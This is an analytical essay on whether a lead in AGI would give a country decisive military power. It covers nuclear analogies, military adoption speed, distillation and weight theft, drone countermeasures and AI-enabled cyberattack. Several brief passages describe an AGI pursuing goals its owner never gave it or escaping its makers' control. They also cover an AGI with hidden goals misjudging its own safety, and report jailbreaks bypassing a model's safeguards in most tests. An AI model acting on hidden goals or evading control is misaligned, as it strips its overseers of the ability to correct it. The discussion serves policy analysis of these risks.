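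A bomb either explodes or it doesn't, but AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the strategic value of AI grows continuously. There may be no single day on which a country acquires it, and a rival might not notice if there were. In *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw?* (2025), an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Iskander Rehman recalls that aircraft with special paper filters picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet test. Some senior American officials still did not want to believe it, and Panda adds that Truman seemed to doubt the Soviet bomb well after 1949. Rehman expects no comparable way to detect superintelligence. Neither the leader nor its rival may be able to tell when the threshold has been crossed, and people may accept only gradually that it has. Panda suggests that AI may never have its "Hiroshima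 moment" and could instead change warfare over a long period, as electricity and aviation did.

The two technologies also differ in who owns them. Governments have always controlled nuclear weapons, while private companies build most advanced AI, and some publish their models for anyone to download. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable in February 2026 compared the Manhattan Project, which cost less than $50 billion in today's money, with more than $400 billion of current investment in AI data centers. If an American company built AGI first, the US government would not automatically gain a new weapon. But the government can intervene. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned in July.

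Gibbons compares the heads of these companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. They too make decisions that could harm millions of people, though the harm would come later, when others misused the model. She finds the comparison useful because it highlights the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. But Panda and Christopher LaRoche argued in a 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, which Gibbons quotes, that nuclear weapons hold "no comparable analog" to the public release of such a capability. Unlike a president who launches a missile, a company that sells its best model worldwide shares part of its country's advantage with everyone who can buy it, including rivals.

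The bomb has one military use, and since 1945 governments have relied on it almost entirely as a threat. In 1946 the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the chief purpose of armed forces would now be to avert wars, not win them. AI already helps armies choose targets, plan supplies and break into computers, and no country treats each use as a step toward catastrophe. This makes AI easier to use than the bomb, which helps the advocates' case. But because AI's uses are so varied, the advantage would have to come from many improvements in different areas, and an army would have to put each one into practice.

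Finally, a nuclear bomb can explode by accident, but it cannot pursue a goal that its owner never gave it, as an AGI might. Rehman argues that nuclear security comes down to controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. AI safety also requires controlling a system that might outwit its makers. A country that led in AGI could therefore lose its advantage to its own system, a risk the United States never faced with its atomic monopoly. Rehman also warns that an enemy who fed false data to a military AI might damage the safeguards that keep it under control. A weaker state that jammed or deceived the leader's superintelligence, otherwise an obvious defense, might therefore set loose a system that neither side could stop.

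### The case for the comparison

Some critics of the comparison still think AI policy can learn from nuclear history. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) find that history most helpful on verification, or checking that others have kept an agreement. IAEA inspectors check that a country has not diverted material from civilian plants to weapons, while arms control treaties let rivals check each other's arsenals. Panda and McKeon conclude that politics limited both kinds of checking more than technology did. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that countries should work on governing AI at home before they aim for international frameworks.

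Others defend the comparison more broadly. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and argues that the comparison can inform policy despite the differences. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth (2026) also sees lessons in Cold War thinking. Rehman considers nuclear deterrence theory the richest body of thought available on mutual vulnerability and escalation. These are good reasons to study the Cold War, but they do not depend on AI giving any country a monopoly.

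Amodei makes the stronger claim, that AI will be the dominant source of both military and economic power. Unlike the bomb, a country of geniuses might design a better bomber and make its owner richer. This is the best argument for "potentially even more so", and it means that the limited gains from the atomic monopoly don't settle how decisive AI would be. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, goes further, arguing that a large AI lead could let a nuclear power disarm its rivals.

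Amodei's main evidence from 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability, he writes, "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He thinks it proves that AI models are now tools of global strategic consequence, and the US government's use of export controls that June suggests it agreed. But a technology can have great strategic consequences without giving anyone a monopoly, and Amodei himself attributes the danger to "frontier models" in general. When discussing safety rules, he compares today's models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and says only that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials, perhaps relatively soon.

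The American lead over China, seven months by one estimate, is also much shorter than the four years in which only the United States had the bomb. It could still be worth more if research moved fast enough. At ten times the normal speed, seven months would produce almost six years of ordinary progress, compared with four years during the atomic monopoly.

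## How quickly could AGI become fielded military power?

New software could reach an army within days of leaving the laboratory, but new missiles, ships and aircraft would probably take years, even if AGI helped to build them. A country that got AGI first could lose most of its advantage to a rival that fielded it faster.

### The normal technology view

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor separate the development of AI from its spread. Development has two stages, inventing new methods and building products that use them. The products then spread as early users learn what they are good for and as organizations and laws adapt. In slides of the same title, Narayanan gives an example of each stage and a limit on its speed. An army would face similar limits.

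| Stage | Civilian example | What limits its speed | Possible military equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas | A new model |
| Products | An AI code editor | A capable model may still be unreliable | A program that recommends targets |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps | Users need time to learn and to avoid dangerous mistakes | One brigade tries the program |
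| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Organizations, laws and norms have to change | New tactics, units and chains of command |

Their model for this is electricity. The first factories to use it often replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor, kept the old shafts and belts, and gained little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor and rearranged the factory around the work. According to Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow*, electric motors took about fifty years from their invention to transform factories. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, cited in the IMF's magazine (2025), found that the gains from steam in Britain also came late, only after 1830, some 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine.

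Narayanan and Kapoor think people mistake access to AI for its diffusion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they point out that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on a given day. Narayanan makes the same point about work in his slides. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

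A breakthrough in AI would not count against their view, because they expect slow effects even if AI improves quickly. They doubt that AI improving itself would change this, since the obstacles to using AI lie mostly outside the AI. But they concede in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that. METR's findings about the faster pace of work at Anthropic are evidence against that judgment.

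In a joint statement in November 2025, *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, agreed that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. In June 2026 the *AI as Normal Technology* newsletter still described AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". The normal-technology view is therefore a better guide to the AI that armies are fielding now than to the superintelligence that Aschenbrenner imagines.

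*AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual effects would not prove that AI resembles earlier technologies. That is fair, but the case for expecting slow fielding doesn't depend on a close resemblance. A more serious objection is that an economy adopts a technology through millions of separate decisions, while a defense minister can order a whole army to adopt it. Such an order would get the software onto every computer, but people would still have to learn to use it well.

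### Ding and Horowitz on who adopts well

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that great powers rise by spreading a general-purpose technology throughout their economies, rather than by inventing it or dominating a new industry. One case in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is the contest between Germany and the United States before the First World War. Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers, and became the stronger economy.

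Ding has since described AI as two races, a sprint to develop a sufficiently advanced system and a marathon to put it to use. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) also considers the harm from accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct an error. Jackson expects AI to cause many such accidents, so the benefit that matters is what remains after subtracting the harm they do. A country that adopted AI later but had fewer accidents could overtake the winner of the sprint.

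Ding's argument depends on the follower being able to get the technology, as German firms could by buying American machine tools. If the leader in AI could keep its rivals from building superintelligence at all, having better schools and engineers would not help them much. His cases also unfolded over decades, so they can't settle what would happen in a two-year race.

The adoption-capacity theory of Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, predicts who will adopt a military innovation from how much money it costs and how much an organization has to change to use it. He set out the theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). An expensive weapon that fits existing units spreads to the countries that can pay for it. An innovation that requires new careers, new training and a new idea of what the force is for favors organizations that experiment, and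 often younger ones. For example, suicide bombing costs very little, but older armed groups such as the Provisional IRA never took it up.

Aircraft carriers require a lot of both. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, which entered service in September 1918. But earlier that year the government had given control of naval aircraft to the new Royal Air Force, and the navy did not fully regain it until 1939. The American and Japanese navies kept their own aircraft and experimented more. In a 1929 exercise, the USS *Saratoga* left the main fleet and launched a mock raid on the Panama Canal. By December 1941, when Japan sent six carriers together against Pearl Harbor, Britain had fallen well behind both countries in carrier aviation.

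The later history of carriers supports the advocates more. Carrier warfare was so costly and hard to learn that few countries followed, and the United States has led in it for some 80 years. It now has 11 large nuclear-powered carriers. China began with an unfinished Soviet hull, which it bought from Ukraine in 1998 and did not put into service until 2012. Although being first did not help Britain, the United States gained a lasting lead by being the first to master the whole system.

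Where AI falls in this scheme depends on how it is used. Training the best model costs billions of dollars, but buying access to one is cheap. Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI developed for commercial markets would spread faster than AI with purely military uses. If many countries can get a good model, the organizational half of his theory matters more. The advantage would go to the armed force most willing to reorganize around AI, which may not belong to the country whose companies invented it.

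### Turning capability into power

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. It takes for granted that AGI exists or is about to, and proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between the two countries:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
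- influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- the political effects that follow from the other changes.

New weapons are only one of the five, and some of the others could weaken the country that built AGI. Its government might lose control of the AI, or face unrest because AI had taken millions of jobs. According to CNAS, success in building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The country would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, which might not always be possible. An AGI might design an excellent robot submarine for closing a strait, but a few hundred old-fashioned mines could do the job for much less.

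CNAS describes its method as informed speculation, so the study is more useful for organizing the question than as evidence about the answer. Its recommendations still suggest that CNAS takes a Chinese lead seriously. The study recommends that Washington rehearse how it might stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

### The Pentagon in 2026

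The US military is trying to shorten every stage of adoption. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy for an "AI-first" force. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026), a critical account, quotes the strategy's central judgment that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. He also ordered that every contract for AI services soon allow "any lawful use".

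The Pentagon has put some commercial AI models into use quickly. According to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), an official said that the Pentagon was using a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Anthropic signed a two-year agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025, and by March 2026 its model Claude was proposing targets in the war on Iran.

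That speed owed a lot to earlier work. Claude ran inside Maven, which the Pentagon had started in 2017, so engineers had already spent years connecting sensors, cleaning up data and getting commanders used to software that recommended targets. A model that required the Pentagon to rebuild its networks or its chain of command would have taken much longer to field.

A political dispute nearly ended the military's use of Claude. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, the day before the war began, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Singh cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the government would have forced Anthropic to keep supplying it until a replacement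 was ready.

In mid-July the Air Force told many of its largest contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software they used for weapons and control systems by 1 September. Within a month it said they could ignore the order for now. Meanwhile the National Security Agency kept using Anthropic's Mythos, and officials were testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks. One recently departed official thought that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

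None of these delays came from a lack of AI capability. The Pentagon had the model and wanted to use it, but could not agree with its maker about who should set the limits. A rival whose government controls its AI companies more tightly might avoid such disputes, but it might also lose the benefit of companies that object when a use seems dangerous.

Hardware takes longer to field. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that major weapons programs were taking almost 12 years on average to deliver even a first usable version. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in October 2001. The first squadron was ready for combat in July 2015, and the Pentagon did not approve full-rate production until March 2024.

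Governments can shorten these times. The US Navy began the Polaris program in late 1955 and had a submarine on patrol with 16 nuclear missiles in November 1960, although it had to develop the missile, the navigation system and the submarine together. Ukraine bought or built only thousands of small drones in 2022 and made more than a million in 2024, largely from commercial parts. Both countries believed their survival was at stake. A government that believed the same about superintelligence would probably need closer to five years than 12 for a large new system, and might need only months for a cheap one.

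### A false report about a Chinese ship

Fast adoption of AI has already produced one dangerous mistake between nuclear powers. According to an intelligence report circulated in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, September 2026). American forces prepared to board the ship but called off the operation after officials found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo (*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, The Straits Times, 2026).

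One of CNN's four anonymous sources said that the report had "almost started a war". In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (2026), the Intercept journalist Sam Biddle takes that almost literally. He argues that a person was supervising the AI throughout, and that the industry should worry more about such uses than about rogue machines. A boarding could have ended in a diplomatic crisis instead of a war, and the account rests on anonymous sources. But the basic problem is familiar from civilian AI, where people come to trust a chatbot because it is usually right, and then someone relies on it when it is wrong.

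The incident also complicates the Pentagon's judgment about speed. Somebody checked the cargo before American troops reached the ship. Such a check looks like a delay when the report is true, but without it the military would act faster on false reports as well as accurate ones.

### How a fielding delay changes the gap

If a leader's research runs at *a* times the normal rate and a rival reaches the same rate *L* years later, the gap in research is (*a* − 1)*L* years of ordinary progress. If both countries then need three years to turn a design into weapons that units can use, the same gap appears in their fielded weapons three years later. The delay still helps the rival, because a rival seven months behind would have its own superintelligence for almost two and a half years before the leader's first new weapons arrived.

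The result changes if one side fields its designs faster than the other. When the leader takes *d* years longer than the rival, the gap in the field is

(*a* − 1)*L* − *ad*.

When research runs at *a* times its normal speed, each extra year the leader takes to field new designs sets its weapons back by *a* years of normal progress. At ten times the normal speed, a seven-month lead gives the leader about five extra years of progress. A rival that could field new designs a little more than six months faster would erase that advantage.

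There may also be a limit to how fast factories and units can absorb progress. If armed forces can absorb only *c* years of progress each year, and *c* is less than *a*, the gap in the field is (*c* − 1)*L*, however fast research runs. The table assumes that research runs at ten times the normal speed and that the leader is two years ahead.

| Fielding | Gap in the field | When it reaches that size |
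|---|---|---|
| Both sides field designs at once | 18 years | End of year 2 |
| Both take 3 years | 18 years | End of year 5 |
| The leader takes 3 years, the rival 2 | 8 years | End of year 4 |
| The leader takes 3 years, the rival 1 | The rival is 2 years ahead | End of year 3 |
| Both can absorb 5 years of progress a year | 8 years | End of year 2 |
| Both can absorb 2 years of progress a year | 2 years | End of year 2 |

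A leader could partly escape the last limit by leaving its early designs unbuilt and waiting to produce only the best one. But if it replaced a tenth of its equipment each year, only about a fifth would be new after two years, and most of its soldiers would still be fighting with old weapons.

A fifth might be enough for some jobs. In the 1991 Gulf War, the F-117 stealth aircraft flew about 2% of the coalition's attack missions and, by the US Air Force's count, struck about 40% of the strategic targets. The limit therefore matters most for jobs that need large numbers, such as holding a long front or hunting every mobile missile launcher in a country the size of China. It matters much less for jobs a few excellent machines could do, and it may hardly matter for software.

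### Could AGI do the slow work itself?

Advocates can answer that all these delays come from people. An AGI could design the factory, write the contracts, train the crews and check the safety documents at the same time and without sleep. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that within a year or two automation will expand the effective workforce of each leading AI company from thousands to hundreds of thousands. A defense ministry with a staff like that would not wait months for a report. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that the obstacles to deployment are structural and do not disappear because AI development speeds up. Which is right depends on the kind of delay.

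**Factories.** Artillery shells are a useful test of how fast production can grow, because they need no new research. In early 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, American factories made about 14,000 155-millimeter shells a month. The Army planned to reach 100,000 a month by October 2025, but by that summer the figure was only about 40,000. Congress had supplied the money and the design was decades old, but the Army lacked machinery, production lines and explosives. The United States had stopped making TNT in 1986 and needed a new plant to resume production.

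AGI could have helped by finding suppliers sooner, planning the plants and guiding inexperienced workers step by step, but it could not have poured the concrete or forged the presses without robots. Even with the money and urgency of the Second World War, Ford's Willow Run bomber plant, begun in 1941, did not reach a rate of one aircraft an hour until 1944. Until robot factories exist, the quickest route is probably to design weapons that existing factories can make, as Ukraine did with drones. This would favor China, which has the most factories.

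**Testing.** The F-35 waited years for full-rate production partly because the Pentagon required 64 simulated missions against advanced enemy defenses, and the simulator was not ready. Programmers had to build it and then prove that it behaved like real aircraft. This delay supports the advocates because AGI could have written the software far faster, though comparing the simulator with real flights would still have taken some time.

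Training may be the easiest delay to shorten. An AGI could give every soldier a private tutor and a realistic opponent to practice against. It could also replace many soldiers. If one drone learned to avoid a new kind of jamming, a software update could give every other drone the same ability that night, whereas a human army might need months of courses. Horowitz's theory would apply less well to such a force, because it is about organizations whose people have to learn new jobs and give up old ones. But officers would still have to decide how to fit the machines into their plans, and a service built around pilots might resist pilotless aircraft.

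AGI could also speed up paperwork, but disagreement causes much of the delay that paperwork gets blamed for. Narayanan and Kapoor point to American air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous costs of failing to modernize it. Writing modernization plans faster would not by itself get the people involved to agree on one. Similarly, an AGI could not have ended the dispute between Hegseth and Anthropic by drafting a better contract unless one of them was willing to give way.

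The hardest step to automate is deciding whether to rely on the AGI. If an AGI with hidden goals or an unnoticed flaw assessed its own safety, those goals or that flaw might also make the assessment wrong. People could have a different AI check it, but two systems trained in similar ways may share faults. The best evidence would come from watching the system in realistic operations, though some failures would appear only when a capable enemy was trying to cause them.

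Leaders can decide to trust a system before they have good reason to, as Hegseth's strategy comes close to recommending. The need for trust is therefore a weaker barrier than the need for concrete or steel, especially in a war that a government expects to lose. A government with a lead of several years could test its AGI properly and still be ahead, but one with a lead of seven months would have to choose between sending a barely tested system into battle and waiting while its rival caught up.

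## Could rivals copy or counter the advantage?

A rival that falls behind in AI can shorten the lead by copying the leader's system, or it can look for ways to counter the weapons that system helps produce. A good countermeasure could make even a long lead matter less, and it might cost far less than catching up.

### How far behind are the followers?

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. Some companies publish theirs, so anyone with enough chips can download and run these "open-weight" models. Others keep the weights of their "closed" models secret and sell only access. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a closed model had first reached the scores of the best open-weight models. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The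 gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

Gaps of this size are normal. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Any state can download open-weight models, so a state with enough chips need not trail the best closed models on the market by more than roughly three or four months.

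The followers are further behind in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had measured a gap of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Barry and AISI used different tests, so the figures do not show that the gap has widened again.

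A lead of this length can still be useful. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months after Anthropic announced the model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 was also good at building complete cyberattacks on its own. Anyone could download GLM-5.3, and simple tricks got past its safeguards in at least 64% of the paper's tests.

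All these figures compare released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The gap that matters for war is between the best systems that rival governments can use, and nobody outside those governments and companies can measure it.

### Distillation and theft

In distillation, a company sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Elbaum (2026) warns in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that rivals can learn from the public models on which the Pentagon's systems depend, without needing to break into those systems. Distillation also helps explain why following takes fewer resources than leading. *Against racing to AGI* cites an argument by Brundage and Werner that each improvement at the frontier takes more computing power and data than the last, while a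 follower can draw on models that already exist.

People disagree about how much Chinese companies owe to distillation. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, argues that Chinese AI does not depend entirely on copying, because Moonshot improved the model after American companies had strengthened their defenses against distillation. Moonshot credits its own inventions, including a new training algorithm. Its progress is some evidence for this, but a company can keep training on answers it collected before the defenses improved.

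A leader could prevent distillation by keeping its best model secret, but it would then lose the sales that help pay for its chips. A spy could also still steal the weights.

Theft would give the rival the leader's model itself instead of an imitation. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and a thief could send it over an ordinary 100-megabit connection in less than a day. If the owner limited the data leaving the computers that hold the weights to ten gigabytes a day, sending the model out would take 100 days, which would give security staff much longer to notice.

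*Against racing to AGI* describes a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would stop even a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and according to the paper, they are very unlikely to reach level four or five with a few months of quick fixes. AI might help them find flaws in their defenses, but it could also help thieves find the same flaws.

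A country that stole an AGI would also need chips to run it. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If China stole an American AGI, it might be able to run about a seventh as many copies as the United States. In Cotra's model of AI research, where labor and experiments count equally, a seventh of the researchers with a seventh of the chips would improve algorithms at a seventh of the speed. China would draw level with the United States at the time of the theft, then fall behind again unless it stole the next model too. But some military jobs, such as planning a single campaign, might need only a small share of the copies China could run.

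### Is AI more like software or a jet engine?

Advanced weapons are much harder to copy than files. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, an influential winter 2018–19 article by Gilli and Gilli, argues that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. It compares Germany, which matched HMS *Dreadnought* within a few years, with China, which struggled to match American stealth fighters despite extensive espionage and access to foreign technology.

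They explained why in an interview with Gady (2019) for The Diplomat. Much of the knowledge behind a modern weapon is tacit, or unwritten, and thousands of people each hold a little of it. Tiny mistakes can be fatal, such as an impurity in a turbine blade or a cooling hole of slightly the wrong width. Even a perfect part may corrode faster because of the metal next to it. China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, but in 2019 its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. It has since put Chinese engines in its J-20 stealth fighter, early versions of which used Russian ones, but this took decades of work despite its espionage.

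A stolen AI model, like any other software, works exactly as well as the original. The ability to develop the next model is harder to copy because it depends partly on researchers' unwritten knowledge of what has already failed. Making the chips is at least as hard as making a jet engine.

Weapons designed by AGI would differ in the same way. A rival that stole new jamming software might have it working within days, but to build a new engine from stolen plans it would still need the alloys, the machine tools and years of practice. If the Gillis are right, a leader's advantage would last longest in complicated hardware. But the leader would also need the most time to build and test that hardware.

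AGI could also weaken the Gillis' argument. In War on the Rocks, they quote the former defense secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors on tacit knowledge: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." If an AGI had learned what a thousand engine specialists know, much of that knowledge would be in its weights, and a thief would get it along with the blueprints. China would still have to build furnaces and test stands, but it could use the AGI's expertise to understand each failed test. The Gillis' evidence therefore applies better to the theft of a weapon design than to the theft of the AGI that produced it.

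### Can a perfect intelligence lose?

A rival that cannot copy the leader may still be able to counter it, as British soldiers countered gas with cotton masks in 1915. In his paper for Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, Weisiger argues that competition in war limits what even a perfect intelligence could achieve. Armies avoid being predictable by using what game theorists call "mixed strategies", choosing partly at random.

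For example, a defender might have one reserve division to place in either the north or the south. An attack where the reserve is waiting succeeds 20% of the time, and an attack in the other place succeeds 80%. If the defender tosses a coin to choose, even the most intelligent attacker succeeds only half the time, because it can't predict the toss.

This works only while the defender's reserve stays hidden. If the attacker's drones found it first, the attacker would win 80% of the time. Better weapons could also raise both of the original percentages. Weisiger's argument is therefore stronger against the idea of a superhuman strategist than against AI that improves sensors and weapons.

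He replies that attacking dispersed, well-hidden defenders would still bring heavy losses, and he thinks well-supplied defenders with advanced AI would become even harder to dislodge. He also thinks much of the benefit of AI's speed would arrive well before AGI, so a rival a year behind might already react fast enough to avoid a rout.

### Drones and countermeasures in Ukraine

Weisiger points to the war in Ukraine, where engineers on each side have worked to counter every successful weapon the other has used. With drones, this happened quickly.

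| Date | Move |
|---|---|
| February–March 2022 | Ukraine uses large Turkish-made TB2 drones to destroy Russian vehicles and air defenses |
| Summer 2022 | Russia has organized its air defenses and jammers well enough to keep most TB2s away from the front |
| 2023 | Both sides turn to small, cheap first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into the target by video |
| Late 2023 to early 2024 | Both sides put more and more jammers on vehicles and in trenches to cut the drones' radio links |
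| March 2024 | Ukrainian specialists examine a captured Russian drone that its pilot controls through an optical fiber |
| August 2024 | Russia begins using fiber-optic drones in quantity, in its Kursk region |
| February 2025 | Russia hangs nets over about 2 kilometers of road near Bakhmut, and Ukraine later covers many of its own supply roads |

A fiber-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it, often for 10 kilometers or more. The pilot's commands travel along the cable as light, so there is no radio signal to jam, but the spool is heavy and the cable can catch on trees. Russia lost its monopoly on these drones within about a year, as Ukraine was also using them by early 2025.

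Each of these advantages lasted between a few months and roughly a year. The countermeasures defeated particular drones but did not stop drones from becoming central to the war. The Republic of Agora (2025) describes the growth in their numbers as a change in quantity that became a change in quality. In 2019 Mauro Gilli told Gady that the debate about drone warfare had almost faded away, partly because basic countermeasures worked so well against the drones of the time. He was mistaken, and anyone who expects countermeasures to make military AI unimportant could be making the same mistake.

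The war in Ukraine is good evidence of how fast two armies with similar technology adapt. Both sides could buy the same commercial parts and study each other's wreckage. The war is weaker evidence about a conflict in which one side's engineers think many times faster than the other side's.

### Whom does AI favor in RAND's four contests?

In the RAND study that divides warfare into four contests, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) look beyond individual weapons to the kinds of force that AI would help. Their overall advice, as quoted by the MIT Security Studies Program, is that American forces should use AI in ways that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". This implies that AI tends to favor quantity over quality, hiding over finding and decentralized over centralized command. In the cyber contest, the advice favors defenders who can keep working after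 an attack gets through.

AI lets an army use as many drones as its factories can make, because a drone that flies itself doesn't need a trained pilot. It is less clear whether large numbers help the attacker. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that growing numbers often help the attacker at first and the defender later. A few hundred drones might be enough to break through one weak point, but a defender with a million could guard every point.

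AI can search satellite images for targets much faster than people can, but it also helps with deception, and hiding is easier than finding. Better sensors could reverse the hider's advantage if they could distinguish real targets from false ones cheaply enough.

Under mission command, a commander sets the goal and lets subordinates decide how to reach it. AI could let one headquarters direct thousands of machines at once, but an enemy could cut off that control by jamming the headquarters' communications or bombing it. Machines that can decide for themselves how to reach a goal would keep fighting, which matters most against an enemy as good at jamming as Russia has been.

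None of these four results automatically helps the country with the best AI. A follower with many factories, good decoys and junior officers used to making decisions could benefit more than a leader that relied on a few expensive aircraft and one headquarters. The leader could also reorganize, possibly on the advice of its AGI.

### Does one capability level dominate the one below?

*Against racing to AGI* describes AI progress as a series of numbered capability levels. People who expect the winner of the race to dominate seem to assume that at some level *N*, AI can overpower anyone whose AI is at level *N* − 1. The paper doubts this, suggesting that AI at level 30 might overpower a rival at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29.

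A lead of a given length covers more levels when progress is faster. If each level takes two months, a three-month lead is one and a half levels. If an intelligence explosion cut the time per level to six days, the same lead would be 15 levels. The rival might go through the same explosion three months later, but until then the leader would have the kind of gap that the paper describes as potentially decisive.

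The paper mainly answers that such a fast intelligence explosion would make people more likely to lose control of the AI, and a state cannot dominate others with a system it does not control. This is a good reason for a government not to want an intelligence explosion, but a leading state that did keep control might still be militarily unbeatable.

### Could the leader change weapons faster than rivals counter them?

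Advocates can also reply that a fast enough leader would introduce its next weapon before anyone had countered the last. Suppose the leader fields a new kind of weapon every *T* months and the rival needs *C* months to counter each one. On average, the leader then has *C*/*T* kinds of weapon that the rival cannot yet counter. If the leader fielded a new kind every two months and the rival needed six months to counter each, the leader would always have three uncountered kinds. If the rival's own AI cut those six months to one, the leader would have an uncountered weapon only half the time.

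The reply holds only if factories and armed forces can keep up with the designs, which is doubtful until robots do most of the building and fighting. At two months per weapon, the leader would replace equipment several times faster than either army in Ukraine did.

It also assumes that each new weapon needs a new counter. Radio jammers don't work against drones controlled through optical fiber, but a net can stop a drone however its pilot controls it. Digging in, spreading out and using decoys work against many weapons, including some the defender has never seen. To get around these defenses, the leader would need fundamentally different technology, such as a sensor that could see through earth, not just a faster supply of better drones.

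Finally, the leader would have to do enough damage before the rival adapted. Three weapons that the rival had not yet countered could win a battle for an island in a few weeks. They would be less useful in a war that lasted for years, because the rival could capture examples, study them and use its own AI to prepare for the next weapons.

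## Could AI-driven cyberattack be decisive by itself?

If AI produces a decisive weapon, the first will probably be software. A state could copy it at almost no cost, use it against thousands of targets at once, and skip the years of building and testing that missiles and aircraft require. During 2026, AI became extremely good at finding flaws in software. But to disable an armed force, an attacker must also reach its computers, predict what will happen when they fail, and do enough damage before people repair them.

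### Mitre's million programmers

In March 2025 Mitre asked senators what the US government would do if an AI company announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers as capable as the top 1% of humans. For comparison, the teams that carry out US Cyber Command's operations had about 6,200 people when they reached full strength in 2018.

The number of programmers matters because military networks differ and an attacker has to study each one. Suppose ten people need a year to prepare an attack on one network. Cyber Command's 6,200 people could then prepare 620 attacks a year if they did nothing else, and Mitre's million programmers could prepare 100,000. A state with that many programmers could plan to hit a whole country's air defenses, supply depots, ports and headquarters on the same morning.

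A few months might also be long enough to prepare and launch a cyberattack, so a short lead in AI could be useful. This is the best support for Aschenbrenner's suggestion that a lead of a few months could be decisive.

Mitre told the senators only that such a model could cause "a significant disruption of the current cyber offense-defense balance". The disruption could favor either side, since the million programmers could also repair their own country's software.

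### What Mythos found

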